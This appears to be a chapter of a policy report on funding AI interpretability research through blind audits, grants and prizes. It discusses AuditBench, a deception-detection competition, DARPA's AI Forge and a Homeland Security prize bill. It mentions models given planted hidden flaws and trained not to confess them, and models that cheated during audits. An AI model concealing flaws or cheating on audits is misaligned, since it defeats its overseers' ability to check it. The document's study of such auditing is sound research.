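Pre-release tests also look different from real use. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) scored how well transcripts of automated audits passed for real coding sessions. The audits scored 4.6% on average, and 32.8% when the auditor had real instructions, tools and code. However, the added realism did not significantly change how often the models cheated, so unrealistic tests may be less misleading than those scores suggest.

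### Beating auditors who see only behaviour

An agency could also require a team to find more flaws than auditors who see only a model's behaviour. In a call for grant proposals, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences similarly asked for interpretability tools that outperform simpler baselines and work in realistic cases.

AuditBench suggests that nobody would have been paid for meeting such a target in early 2026. The agent's three best tools all worked from outside the model, running many varied prompts written by a second AI system and returning the answers. Tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models trained more strongly not to confess.

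With sparse autoencoders, the agent detected one model's hidden bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone and 15 of 16 with each of two outside tools. These results predate the Jacobian lens and depend partly on the agent. In one case, the autoencoder correctly pointed to programming problems as the area to investigate, but the agent then asked generic questions and missed the flaw. A more capable agent could therefore meet the target without any progress in interpretability.

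This target would be easy to meet against a weak opponent. If the agency asked for 20 percentage points more than ordinary chat achieves, AuditBench's best outside tool would qualify, even though it involves no interpretability. The agency would have to pay the behaviour-only auditors enough to make them try to win. It would also have to choose the planted flaws carefully, because flaws that only one side's methods were likely to find would favour that side.

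### The Schmidt Sciences competition

In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, with the research group Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric, ran a competition between teams that hide deception and teams that detect it. Schmidt Sciences explains in *AI Interpretability* that the blinded design would force entrants to uncover deceptive behaviour they did not know about in advance.

The hiding teams prepared sets of statements made by language models, with each statement labelled as a lie or as honest. A model counts as lying if it states something it believes to be false, and the organisers infer its beliefs from what it says consistently when it has no reason to lie. This makes lying measurable, but a model that stated the same falsehood in every context would count as honest.

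The detecting teams had four weeks in June and July to write software that could use a model's answers, its internals or both. According to Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), nine teams produced the hidden data, and the organisers would rank detectors by their average AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement, so guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1.

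The average can hide a serious weakness. A detector that scored 0.95 on eight datasets and 0.5 on the ninth would average 0.90 despite being useless against one kind of lie. AUROC also does not set the score at which a detector should raise an alarm, so a government would have to choose that threshold before using it. The rules also allow a detector to win without using the model's internals. That suits the organisers, who want to know how much access to internals adds, but not an agency whose prize is meant to advance interpretability.

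The payments give a rough idea of what a test costs. *Red Team*, the call for hiding teams, offered each one $10,000, up to $2,000 for computing, and another $15,000 for data that met an agreed specification. If all nine teams received the full amount, the hidden data cost $243,000, almost five times the $50,000 prize pool.

### A standards group at NIST

A permanent body could maintain a test of this kind. The AI Interpretability and Control Standards Working Group that Bau and colleagues wanted at NIST would mainly write technical standards for secure outside access to models' internals. Those standards would not specify what auditors have to find.

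NIST could extend the group's remit, since its staff have already run blind tests for TrojAI. It would do better to start with procedures than with a fixed measure of understanding. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two goals. One is to find only the parts that help a model do a task, and the other is to find every part that affects how it does the task. A standard based on one of these now could steer the field towards the wrong goal for years. Rules about who plants the flaws, who holds the answer key and when to retire a used model would remain useful even if the measure changed.

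### A sample specification

An agency that wanted to announce a target today might combine a blind audit with a margin over behaviour-only auditors:

- **Models.** The test has 40 models, 20 with a planted flaw and 20 without. The clean models have had similar amounts of extra training and have harmless oddities.
- **Planting.** Several independent teams plant 20 different flaws by at least four methods, and nobody publishes them beforehand.
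- **Detection.** For each model it considers flawed, the contestant submits one description of what the model does wrong and when. Judges who do not know whose description they are reading must match at least 16 of the 20 flaws (80%).
- **False alarms.** The contestant may wrongly accuse at most two clean models. A natural flaw that the judges can reproduce does not count against it.
- **Margin.** The contestant must find at least five more flaws than the best of three behaviour-only teams, which have the same time and earn a bonus for every flaw they find.
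- **Attempts.** Each contestant may try a given set of models once.

The written description matters because a detector that only raises an alarm might satisfy a buyer who wants to screen models, but would not explain anything. Judging explanations is feasible. Taylor and colleagues had a referee score how clearly the auditors presented their evidence, and in a 2024 competition described by Reese and colleagues, 100 people tried to identify a planted trigger from the image a tool had produced. With one tool, 92% recognised a clownfish, but only 5% recognised wood grain, fewer than expected from guessing among the eight options.

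Neither the British auditors nor the AuditBench agent came close to this standard. If behaviour-only teams improved enough to find 16 flaws, nobody could meet the margin, because a contestant would have to find 21 flaws and there are only 20. That would be hard on the contestants but reasonable for the public, which would already have a cheaper way to find most of the flaws.

### What 16 out of 20 would prove

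Suppose a contestant finds 16 of the 20 flaws. Its true success rate on flaws of this kind probably differs from 80%, because it may have been lucky or unlucky in the flaws it drew. If the true rate is *p*, and success on one flaw does not affect success on another, the chance of finding exactly *k* flaws is C(20, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*), where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* flaws from 20.

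Adding up the probabilities of finding 16 to 20 flaws shows that a contestant with a true rate of 56% would find 16 or more about 2.5% of the time. The same sum for 0 to 16 flaws shows that a contestant with a true rate of 94% would find 16 or fewer about as often. The 95% interval therefore runs from roughly 56% to 94%, so the tool could miss almost half of such flaws or hardly any.

A contestant with a true detection rate of 60% would reach the 80% mark about 5% of the time. If ten such contestants entered and their results were independent, at least one would reach it 41% of the time. A contestant with a true rate of 80% would fall short 37% of the time. The false-alarm rule is no more precise, since two wrong accusations among 20 clean models are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from about 1% to 32%.

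The margin might also be due to luck. If the contestant found every flaw that the behaviour-only team found and five more, two equally good teams would produce a result that lopsided about 3% of the time. If it found eight that the other team missed and missed three that the other team found, the margin would still be five, but the chance would be 11%.

More models would give a more precise answer but cost more to audit. The British auditors spent 160 hours on five models in their first attempt, or 32 hours each. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid human researchers in its comparison with AI agents, one team's work would cost roughly the following:

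| Flawed models (plus as many clean ones) | Flaws found | 95% interval | Hours for one team | Cost for one team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 56% to 94% | 1,280 | $192,000 |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 6,400 | $960,000 |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% | 12,800 | $1.9 million |

The sample specification requires at least four teams, so the auditing would cost about $770,000 even with 40 models. Schmidt Sciences offered at most $27,000 for one set of hidden data. If that amount also paid for one flawed model and one clean one, building the 40 models would add $540,000. A $1.3 million test might be acceptable for a $20 million prize but would make little sense for a $1 million one.

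Automation would reduce the cost of auditing. TrojAI could use thousands of models because it tested software instead of people. But the agency would still have to pay for new flaws, because repeated runs on old ones are no substitute. AuditBench involves 896 runs for each set of tools but only 14 different behaviours, so it provides much less evidence about how a tool would handle a new behaviour than one might expect from the number of runs.

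The agency could instead test everyone on 40 models and give those who passed a second test on 40 new ones. If we count only the 80% mark, a contestant with a true rate of 60% would pass both rounds about once in 400 attempts, and one with a true rate of 90% would pass both 92% of the time. A contestant with a true rate of 80% would pass both only 40% of the time, compared with 63% for a single round. The agency would have to offer a prize about 60% larger to give that contestant the same expected winnings as a single round would.

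## Grants and directed research programmes

An agency that awards grants can avoid most of the cost of such a test, because it pays for effort and doesn't have to prove that anyone succeeded. It must still decide who chooses the research questions. Researchers choose them under an ordinary grant, while in a directed programme a manager at the agency chooses them and can end a project that isn't working.

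DARPA has directed research in this area since 2017, when its explainable AI programme began. In June 2026, DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched AI Forge, which the White House had called for in its Action Plan a year earlier.

### Who chooses the question

For an ordinary grant, an agency announces a broad field, researchers propose projects, and other scientists rank the proposals. The winners typically get several years of funding and little interference. If a project goes badly, the agency usually lets the grant run out. In a directed programme, a manager specifies the problems first, then hires teams under contract and sets deadlines for results.

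Some programmes fall between grants and directed research. In the Pentagon's Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, officials pick the subject areas and researchers propose the projects. Reviewers for the 2026 round read 451 short papers, asked for 74 full proposals and chose 20 teams, according to Executive Gov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards*. Each team will get about $7.5 million over five years if its research progresses and Congress keeps providing the money.

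Grants suit foundational work when nobody knows which question is right, because a hundred researchers will try more ideas than one manager would think of. A directed programme is better for work that the whole field needs but no single laboratory has much reason to do, such as building hidden test models or comparing everyone's methods on the same data, both of which TrojAI did. A programme manager can also back an approach that most researchers have passed over. DARPA's CLARA programme, described at its launch in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026), tries to combine machine learning with automated logical reasoning so that engineers can check a system's conclusions by proof. If that worked, there would be less need to explain a black box afterwards.

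The power to end projects is useful only if early results help predict which projects will succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project costs $1 million a year for three years and has a one-in-five chance of success. An agency with $9 million could fund three projects to the end, with a 49% chance of at least one success. For the same total, it could start five, stop three after a year and finish the other two. The chance of at least one success would rise to 67% if the first-year results reliably identified which projects would succeed, but fall to 36% if they were uninformative, because the manager would be choosing the two to finish at random.

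Promising early results from sparse autoencoders repeatedly misled the people working on them. In 2024, a programme manager might well have stopped all other work to concentrate on them. Grant reviewers could have made the same mistake, but they would have had to repeat it across many separate funding decisions.

Medical research provides some evidence that longer, more flexible funding leads to more influential work. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on shorter federal grants for specified projects. The Institute, a charity, supports people for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. Its scientists wrote more highly cited papers but also more that were rarely cited, as one would expect from people taking bigger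 risks. These results may instead reflect the Institute's skill at choosing scientists on the rise, which matching on past achievements can't entirely rule out.

### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA wanted its explainable AI programme to produce explanations for the people who would use AI systems, such as an intelligence analyst deciding whether to trust a flagged image. Gunning (2017), who managed the programme at the time, listed in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* what such a user might ask: why the system did something, why it didn't do something else, when it succeeds or fails, when to trust it, and how to correct a mistake.

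*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes three parts of the work. Eleven teams built models that were easier to explain and designed ways of presenting the explanations. A separate team studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory helped work out how to evaluate the results. Some teams worked on analysing data such as images and video, and others on autonomous systems.

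The teams tested their explanations on people, which many researchers in the field had not done. Typically, some participants saw only an AI system's answer while others also saw an explanation. The teams then assessed how satisfied the participants were, whether they could predict what the system would do, how well they did the task and whether they trusted the system when they should.

An explanation can make users more satisfied without making their decisions more accurate. Suppose an AI system is right in 80 cases out of 100, and an analyst working alone is right in 70. An analyst who accepts every answer will score 80 without understanding any of them. An explanation that helps the analyst catch ten of the system's 20 mistakes, without rejecting any correct answers, raises the score to 90. A fluent but false explanation might leave the score at 80 while making the analyst happier and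 more trusting, so a programme that measured only satisfaction would reward it.

Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) wrote the official retrospective as the programme ended. They concluded that people preferred systems that explained their decisions, but that explanations improved performance only on sufficiently difficult tasks. Explanations were most useful when the system was wrong or faced an unusual case. The effort of reading them could also make people do worse. No technique worked for every kind of user and task.

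These findings are sensible and probably still hold, since most of them concern people. A hospital that buys an interpretability tool today should expect doctors to ignore explanations that take too long to read. The techniques are less useful now. Many explained a single decision by a fairly small network, for instance by highlighting the parts of a photograph that most influenced its label. A large language model may write several pages or work through hundreds of steps on its own, and a heat map over the user's prompt would explain very little of that.

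The programme may have contributed most to current interpretability through work that wasn't mainly about users. It helped pay for *GAN Dissection* (2018), in which David Bau and colleagues found that some groups of neurons in picture-generating networks corresponded to objects such as trees. When they switched off the tree neurons, trees disappeared from the pictures. The later experiment that swapped Texas for California inside a language model used the same logic. Bau now directs the National Deep Inference Fabric.

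The example suggests that the programme's lasting value lay partly in the people it supported and in methods that later proved useful for other purposes. DARPA does not deserve credit for everything its researchers did afterwards, however, and Bau had other funders. A manager with a strict list of user questions might have cut that project as off topic.

### What AI Forge counts as interpretability

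AI Forge covers AI control and robustness to attack as well as interpretability. DARPA defines interpretability as the science of making the "behavior, decisions, and impacts of AI systems" understandable to humans, which includes outside testing. Its guide sets five interpretability challenges:

1. **Causes.** Find which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions, well enough for an operator to predict and audit what it will do.
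2. **Slow failures.** Trace the cause of a failure that appears only after a long series of interactions, without access to the model's internals.
3. **Automation.** Generate explanations for different users automatically, while checking that they are true as well as fluent.
4. **Agents.** Explain how a system that sets goals, makes plans and uses tools came to take a particular series of actions.
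5. **Scientific discovery.** Judge the work of AI systems that may know more about a scientific subject than the people checking it.

Only the challenge on causes clearly requires researchers to study a model's internals. The challenge on slow failures excludes such study, and the challenge on scientific discovery is mostly about evaluation. DARPA could therefore fund a full set of interpretability projects without adding much to our understanding of how models work. This loosely resembles the problem with the word "explainable" in older plans.

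There is a practical case for the broad definition, because an army that buys a closed model can't examine its internals, and the best tools in AuditBench didn't use them. DARPA also asks for testable claims about causes, which is a better standard than most of the 2025 proposals set, since many current methods show only that something mattered. But anyone who later wants to know how much AI Forge spent on interpretability in the narrower sense will have to read the list of projects.

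DARPA justifies the programme with a common argument for public funding, that these problems are underfunded because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. Yet eight leading AI companies took part in the January 2026 workshop where participants agreed on the challenges, and some of their customers would presumably pay to know why an agent had deleted their files. It makes sense to consult the companies because they know the technical problems better than anyone, but they also have an interest in getting the government to pay for research they would otherwise do themselves.

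DARPA asks for results to be open, so if the government pays for work that a company would have done anyway, it should at least get that work published. According to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the forum's website, projects should release their work under permissive open-source licences.

### How AI Forge awards money

On 1 June 2026, DARPA issued a request for information asking universities to describe their expertise, and gave them three weeks to reply. It received nearly 130 responses, one per university, so they show wide interest but not how many good projects there are.

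A non-profit, Riverside Research, runs the competition. Universities submit a five-page abstract, and a governing council invites some of them to present their ideas at a pitch day. The council picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a contract with each. A project lasts 12 months and ends with a demonstration to the council. GovSignals expects a new call about every six months, and DARPA plans to revise the challenges just as often.

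Project sizes have already changed. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the official request for information, gives a range of "$750K to $3M or higher". The first round had a cap of $1.5 million, which included overheads but not computing.

The Pentagon gave a total for the programme on 8 October 2026, when it announced an agreement to work with the National Science Foundation. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE's Genesis Mission* describes AI Forge as a $40 million initiative. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* reprints the press release, which gives the same figure but not the number of years or each agency's share.

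The full $40 million would fund 26 projects at the first round's cap. An even split among the three fields would give interpretability about $13 million, enough for eight or nine such projects. That sum is less than a tenth of what Goodfire reportedly raised in February 2026. Some of the $40 million will presumably go to administration, and perhaps to computing.

No university seems to have received any of it yet. On 26 August, the forum's website listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. The first round had closed by the following day, according to another GovSignals page, but DARPA's main programme page still listed no winners in late October. Selection was probably still going on, so it would be unfair to call AI Forge a failure, but it can't yet count as evidence that directed programmes work.

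Several of the rules seem likely to keep good research out of the programme. Each university may submit only one abstract per round, on one challenge. If it submits several, the council will consider only the first that meets the rules. A university with five strong interpretability groups therefore gets no more entries than one with none, although researchers may join other universities' teams without limit. The rule reduces the number of abstracts to read, but it leaves much of the selection to university administrations, where seniority may count for more than the idea.

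Only American citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Other researchers may take part if they get approval before the pitch stage. DARPA has security reasons for this, though it classifies the work as fundamental research and wants the results released openly. The restriction makes it harder to recruit people who could start at once, in a field that may already be short of experienced researchers.

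An AI Forge project also lasts only one year and gets at most $1.5 million. The average team in the Pentagon's multidisciplinary initiative gets that amount every year for five years. A year may be enough to test an existing method on a new kind of model, but it is too little funding for a professor to safely admit a doctoral student. If AI Forge mainly funds people who already work in the field, it will do little to ease the shortage of researchers, and more of its money may go into higher pay.

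### Open and specified topics

The best evidence on whether an agency should specify its topics comes from grants to small businesses, and most of it from the economist Sabrina Howell. Under the Small Business Innovation Research programme, large American research agencies must reserve part of their research budgets for small companies.

In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Howell compared companies ranked just above and just below the cut-off for the Department of Energy's Small Business Innovation Research grants. A first-stage award of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later attracting venture capital from roughly 10% to 19%. It also led to more patents and higher revenue. The second-stage awards, of around $1 million, achieved much less.

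Howell thought the awards more likely helped companies by paying for a prototype to test whether their technology worked than by acting as a seal of approval for investors. The effect was strongest for companies that had trouble raising money elsewhere. A grant like this would probably do little for an interpretability company like Goodfire, which has had no such trouble, but it might greatly help two researchers with an untested tool.

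Howell, Rathje and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of choosing topics in *Opening up Military Innovation*. The US Air Force had traditionally asked small companies for particular technologies. In 2018 it also began running open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might use. Winning an open award raised a company's chances of attracting venture capital and of selling its technology to the military. Winning a conventional award had no measurable effect on either, but it made the company more likely to win further small-business awards.

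Open competitions also attracted younger companies, so part of the difference may be due to who applied. But the economists also found that conventional topics produced better results when they were less specific, which suggests that the freedom itself helped.

This evidence does not apply directly to AI Forge. Venture capital investment is a poor measure of foundational research, and many people who might find out how a model works do not want to start a company. AI Forge's challenges, such as "Which internal mechanisms cause a decision", are also much broader than a typical Air Force topic. The clearest lesson is that narrow topics tend to attract people who already know how to answer them rather than newcomers. AI Forge creates a different barrier for newcomers by accepting only universities as lead applicants, so start-ups and independent research groups have to find a university willing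 to include them.

An agency could test whether open grants or directed programmes work better for interpretability research. It could put a quarter of its interpretability budget into an open competition and the rest into a directed programme, use the same reviewers for both, and publish the scores of losing applicants in a form that economists could study later. This would cost very little and give the next agency to run a programme more evidence to work from.

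### Whether academics can get at the models

Some people doubt that universities should get the money, because universities lack the most capable models and the computers to run them. Matthew Marge, who manages DARPA's AI Forge programme, largely accepts that universities have this limitation. In DARPA's announcement of the programme, he said that research requiring both massive scale and deep, mission-driven work is hard to pursue in a company or a university alone.

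Grant money can fairly easily pay for the computing a researcher needs to run a large model. If the model is closed, it can also pay for permission to send prompts, since companies sell that access by the word. But only the developer can give the researcher a way to see and change what happens inside a closed model.

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource mostly addresses the first two. NSF has led a pilot version since early 2024, which gives researchers time on government computers and credits with commercial providers. The Center for AI Policy's *A Potential Force-Multiplier for AI Research Investments* (2025) put the pilot's initial federal funding at $30 million and listed up to $51 million in contributions from three companies. Microsoft offered $20 million in computing credits, Nvidia $30 million in support, and OpenAI up to $1 million in credits for its models.

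The Center, an advocacy group, argued from this that a modest federal investment could attract a larger private one. The companies probably valued their contributions at near list price, so they may have given up much less than $51 million. They also gain customers who have learned to use their products. Credits for a closed model are useful for outside testing but don't give researchers access to its internals. An interpretability researcher would get more from the computing time, which can be used to run an open-weight model and inspect all its internal values.

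NSF is adding more computing. Bennet (2026), in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*, reported in August that the agency would start with ten regional hubs and encourage them to connect to national AI resource centres. An even split would give each hub $10 million. Interpretability researchers will have to compete with everyone else who uses AI for this computing.

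The National Deep Inference Fabric, which NSF gave about $9 million in 2024, is built specifically for studying the inside of models. Running a very large model takes a cluster of expensive chips, and if only one researcher used the cluster, most of the chips would sit idle between experiments. The Fabric keeps one copy of a model running for many people at once. A researcher writes an experiment, such as "replace this pattern at layer 40 and record the answer", on an ordinary laptop and sends it to the shared computers, which run it and return the result.

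So far, this works for open-weight models. The same design could in principle let outsiders experiment on closed models, because the parameters would never leave the company's computers. Developers would reasonably worry that someone who recorded enough of a model's internal activity might learn trade secrets or train a copy, so they would want to limit the data they returned. They might also prefer outsiders not to find certain things. A university grant cannot overcome that reluctance, but a government already negotiating with eight companies over AI Forge could ask for access.

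AI Forge doesn't appear to have obtained such access yet. DARPA promises researchers "frontier-scale compute and models", but under the more modest terms on the forum's website, the first round relies on cloud services and applicants should estimate the computing or "model credits" they need. Neither document commits a company to opening up a model's internals. Without access to internals, teams working on the causes challenge will mostly have to use open-weight models, and teams with access only to a closed model will be better suited to the challenge that rules out using internals.

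Open-weight models are enough for developing general methods, but not for telling a hospital whether the closed model it uses has a hidden flaw. It seems reasonable to fund universities to develop methods now, and to make any funding for audits of commercial models conditional on a prior written agreement to provide access.

### Whether grants are too slow

AI Forge's slow start supports the complaint that grants take too long. The White House called for it in July 2025, and 15 months later no project had been announced. If the first projects begin around the end of 2026, their results will arrive around the end of 2027.

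Most of the programme's first 15 months passed before any researcher could apply, while DARPA organised a workshop, negotiated with other agencies and wrote the challenges. Once the call opened, the process moved quickly by government standards, and DARPA asked universities whether they could sign a contract within 30 days of selection. Later rounds will not have to repeat the early work, so those 15 months are a poor guide to how long the next award will take.

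Britain's AI Security Institute was faster. It opened the Alignment Project to applications in July 2025, offering grants of up to £1 million along with computing credits, and announced its first 60 or so grants in February 2026. By then, further contributions, including one from OpenAI, had raised the fund from £15 million to about £27 million. The Institute already had specialist staff and a published list of research questions, and didn't need a new partnership between three agencies. However, only part of the £27 million is for interpretability.

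Private funders have moved even faster. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the philanthropic programme Fast Grants promised scientists a decision within 48 hours. It managed this by using a short application form and a small panel of reviewers, and by accepting that some grants would be mistakes. This approach is reasonable for a $50,000 replication of a published interpretability result, which might take two months and could save other funders millions, but it is poorly suited to choosing a five-year research centre.

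An agency could therefore run both. Small grants, decided within weeks, would fund replications and first attempts. A researcher whose attempt worked could then apply for several years of support without waiting for a new call. Howell's results suggest that small first awards can be good value, and the record of sparse autoencoders suggests that early replications would be too. The agency should fund replications separately, because researchers whose next grant depends on a method have little reason to look hard for a cheaper one that works just as well.

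## Prizes

With an inducement prize, an agency announces a problem, a reward and a test, then pays the first or best team to pass. It doesn't have to guess which applicants will succeed, as it does even with small grants. Two bills in Congress would include interpretability in federal prize competitions.

Inducement prizes differ from awards such as the Nobel Prize, which reward past work that scientists mostly did for other reasons. They also differ from purchase contracts, because the agency may not receive anything it can use. Under the law that governs most federal prizes, the government needs an entrant's written consent to acquire rights in the entrant's invention. An agency could therefore pay $10 million for a tool that finds hidden flaws in AI models and then have to negotiate for permission to run it.

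### When a team will enter

A team that cares only about money will enter if its chance of winning, multiplied by the prize, exceeds its costs. That chance depends partly on how many other teams enter.

Suppose an agency offers $10 million for a tool that passes a blind audit. Each team has to spend $1 million and has a one-in-five chance of passing (these numbers are invented). If several teams pass, the agency draws lots to choose the winner. If *n* teams enter and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8^*n*, and each team's chance of winning is that figure divided by *n*.

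| Teams | Chance that at least one passes | Each team's expected winnings | Total spent by teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $2.00 million | $1 million |
| 4 | 59% | $1.48 million | $4 million |
| 8 | 83% | $1.04 million | $8 million |
| 9 | 87% | $0.96 million | $9 million |
| 14 | 96% | $0.68 million | $14 million |

Eight teams will enter, because a ninth would push each team's expected winnings below its costs. The first and eighth teams spend the same amount, but the first raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points and the eighth by only four. Whether this duplication is wasteful depends on the tool's value to the public. If the tool is worth $10 million, four teams would be ideal, and the other four cost more than they add. If it is worth $100 million, 14 teams would be ideal, and the prize attracts too few.

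The example also assumes that the teams try different methods. If they all used the same method, and it either worked for everyone or for no one, the chance of success would stay at 20% no matter how many teams entered. A second team would only break even. This is a realistic worry in interpretability, where so many people worked on sparse autoencoders at once.

An unreliable test also discourages entry. Under the sample specification above, a tool that truly finds 80% of planted flaws would miss the pass mark 37% of the time. If every good tool in this example had that chance of failing, only four teams would enter, and the chance that anyone won would fall from 83% to 42%.

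Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) studied how the number of entrants affected 9,661 software contests. Extra rivals made each competitor try less hard but made an exceptional solution more likely. The loss of effort mattered more on routine problems, and the better chance of an exceptional solution mattered more on uncertain ones. Interpretability is surely an uncertain problem, so a large field of entrants is probably worth some duplicated work.

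### DARPA's desert races

DARPA offered $1 million in 2004 for a driverless vehicle that could complete a desert route from California to Nevada. Fifteen finalists started, none finished, and the best travelled about seven and a half miles. DARPA (2004) told Congress that the event was a success anyway. The day after the first race, it announced a second, according to DARPA (2014), and doubled the prize.

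For the 2005 race, DARPA cut 195 entrants to 43 semifinalists and then 23 finalists. The prize would go to the fastest vehicle to complete a 132-mile course in under 10 hours, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's won the $2 million with a time of just under seven hours.

Tweney's *Eyes on the Prize* reports that Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, put its costs at about $500,000. A team interested only in the money would have needed more than a 25% chance of winning to justify spending that much. The average finalist had about a 4% chance, so most teams were either overconfident or had other reasons to enter, such as publicity or the pleasure of building a robot. An agency can get a lot of research cheaply from such teams, but it can't count on them to work on less exciting problems.

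The races gave the field experienced people. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009 with Thrun and other veterans of the competitions. But the military fell far short of Congress's goal that a third of its ground combat vehicles operate unmanned by 2015. Crossing an empty desert also doesn't prepare a car to drive around pedestrians, which is partly why DARPA held a third competition in 2007 on a mock city course.

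DARPA reasonably called the 2004 race a success, since the failures showed entrants what to fix. Georgetown University's CSET, a technology policy centre, goes further, arguing that federal prize competitions rarely fail because even one without a winner establishes a benchmark for the field. By that standard, almost no result would count as a failure. An agency should decide beforehand what would, such as no entrant beating the methods available when it announced the prize.

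### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from August 2023 to August 2025, is a closer precedent. Teams built AI systems that searched open-source software for security flaws and repaired them without human help.

DARPA paid out $29.5 million in three stages. It first gave seven small companies $1 million each to take part. After a semifinal in August 2024, the top seven teams received $2 million each. In the final, Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. DARPA had therefore paid out over 70% of the money before the final. The payments to small companies were push funding. Teams had to earn the semifinal awards, but these also funded another year of work.

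In the final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced repairs for 11. This is good evidence that a competition with planted flaws can lead to tools that work on natural ones, at least in computer security.

That may not hold for interpretability, because security flaws are easier to verify. A team could prove a flaw existed by supplying an input that triggered it, and the organisers could check a repair by running that input again and making sure the rest of the program still worked. There is no comparable check for an explanation of why a language model flatters its users.

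The finalists agreed to release their systems as open-source software, and DARPA set aside another $1.4 million for teams that helped get the technology into important software. It is hard to say how much difference the tools will make, because thirteen months after the final, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that, according to the company, can also find unknown flaws by itself. An interpretability prize has the same problem, since a two-year contest could produce excellent tools for a kind of model that companies no longer use.

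Later sales were worth more than the prize to the winner of an earlier DARPA contest. *Federal Prize Competitions* (Crawford and Wulkan, 2021) describes the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven finalists received $750,000 each to build automated defence systems and competed for a top prize of $2 million. The Defense Department later awarded contracts worth $8 million and $45 million for the winning system, Mayhem. A team that expected such contracts could rationally enter even if the prize were much smaller than its costs.

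### Ploughs, medals and Moon landings

The DARPA contests cannot show what researchers would have done without them, but economic historians have better evidence on the effects of prizes. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) studies competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held between 1839 and 1939 for farm machinery and other inventions. Prizes greatly increased the number of entries and seem to have improved the quality of patents in the same technologies.

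For part of the period, the Society chose prize categories by a fixed rotation, so a category's turn had little to do with how promising it was. The effect on patents was especially clear in those years, which suggests that it didn't arise just because the Society offered prizes in fields that were already advancing. The economists also found that inventors hadn't simply moved from other work.

Medals had more effect than money. A manufacturer could presumably sell more ploughs by advertising a gold medal, because farmers trusted the judges, who could try the machines. A federal medal for interpretability might similarly help a company sell its tools, but only if hospitals and armies believed the test for the medal measured something they needed.

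Even a generous prize can fail to produce a winner. In 2007 Google offered $20 million to the first privately funded team to land a robot on the Moon, drive it 500 metres and send back video, with another $10 million for other achievements. The organisers extended the deadline several times, but the competition ended in March 2018 without a landing. They had paid some teams about $6 million for reaching milestones, and said that teams had raised more than $300 million. A private company first made a fully successful landing in 2025, under a NASA contract.

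Google kept most of its money, as advocates of prizes promise, but the teams and their backers bore the loss. An agency that offered an unrealistic interpretability prize could likewise use up several years of scarce researchers' time without paying for it. A prize that lapses can still be won if the sponsor renews it. The hotelier Raymond Orteig offered $25,000 in 1919 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris. He renewed the offer after it lapsed, and Charles Lindbergh won in 1927, by which time aircraft had improved.

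### The Homeland Security prize bill

Senators Maggie Hassan and Jim Banks introduced the *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (S. 3336) in December 2025. It would require the Department of Homeland Security to start at least one prize competition for interpretability and one for robustness to attack within 270 days of enactment. The interpretability competition would have to be relevant to commercially available or widely used AI products. The department could divide it into phases for frameworks, interpretable models and basic research.

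The bill would authorise $10 million for fiscal years 2026 to 2030, the first of which has already ended. An even split would give interpretability $5 million, or $1 million a year. Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The bill also has a small drafting problem. The authorisation covers the cost of carrying out "this section", but the competitions are in other sections. The sponsors presumably meant the whole act.

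In a press release from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, the sponsors described the bill's funding as some of the first significant federal funding for foundational AI security science. That somewhat overstated its novelty even in 2025, given TrojAI and DARPA's explainable AI programme. AI Forge has since committed four times as much.

The bill does not set a target that an entry must meet to win a prize. Instead, the department would have to consider how far each entry advances broadly applicable principles, how useful it is in high-risk work, and how likely it is to create standards for government or industry. These criteria are sensible for reviewing grants, but none is measurable, and the last requires a forecast. A competition judged this way would resemble a grant round, except that entrants would do the work before the department decided whom to fund.

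The definition of interpretability is also incomplete. It covers how accurately people understand a model's decisions and how its outputs "respond to a change in the inputs". Testing the model's behaviour without examining its internals would satisfy the second part, unless the department's rules required entrants to outperform auditors who use only such tests.

If the department spent $1.3 million of the $5 million on the 40-model audit described earlier, $3.7 million would remain for a prize. In the example above, even a team with no rivals would spend $1 million and expect to win only $740,000, so nobody would enter for the money alone. This sum is better suited to a series of prizes for smaller problems, such as showing whether a published method still works on a newer model.

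The department can run a blind test when the answers are already known. In September 2026 it opened a competition worth up to $999,990 for software that detects biological threats in genetic data, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS S&T Opens AI Prize Challenge for Biodetection*. The final stage is a blinded validation. A similar test for interpretability would first require someone to build models with known flaws. The bill requires the department to consult NIST, whose staff did similar work for TrojAI, but gives NIST no money for the work.

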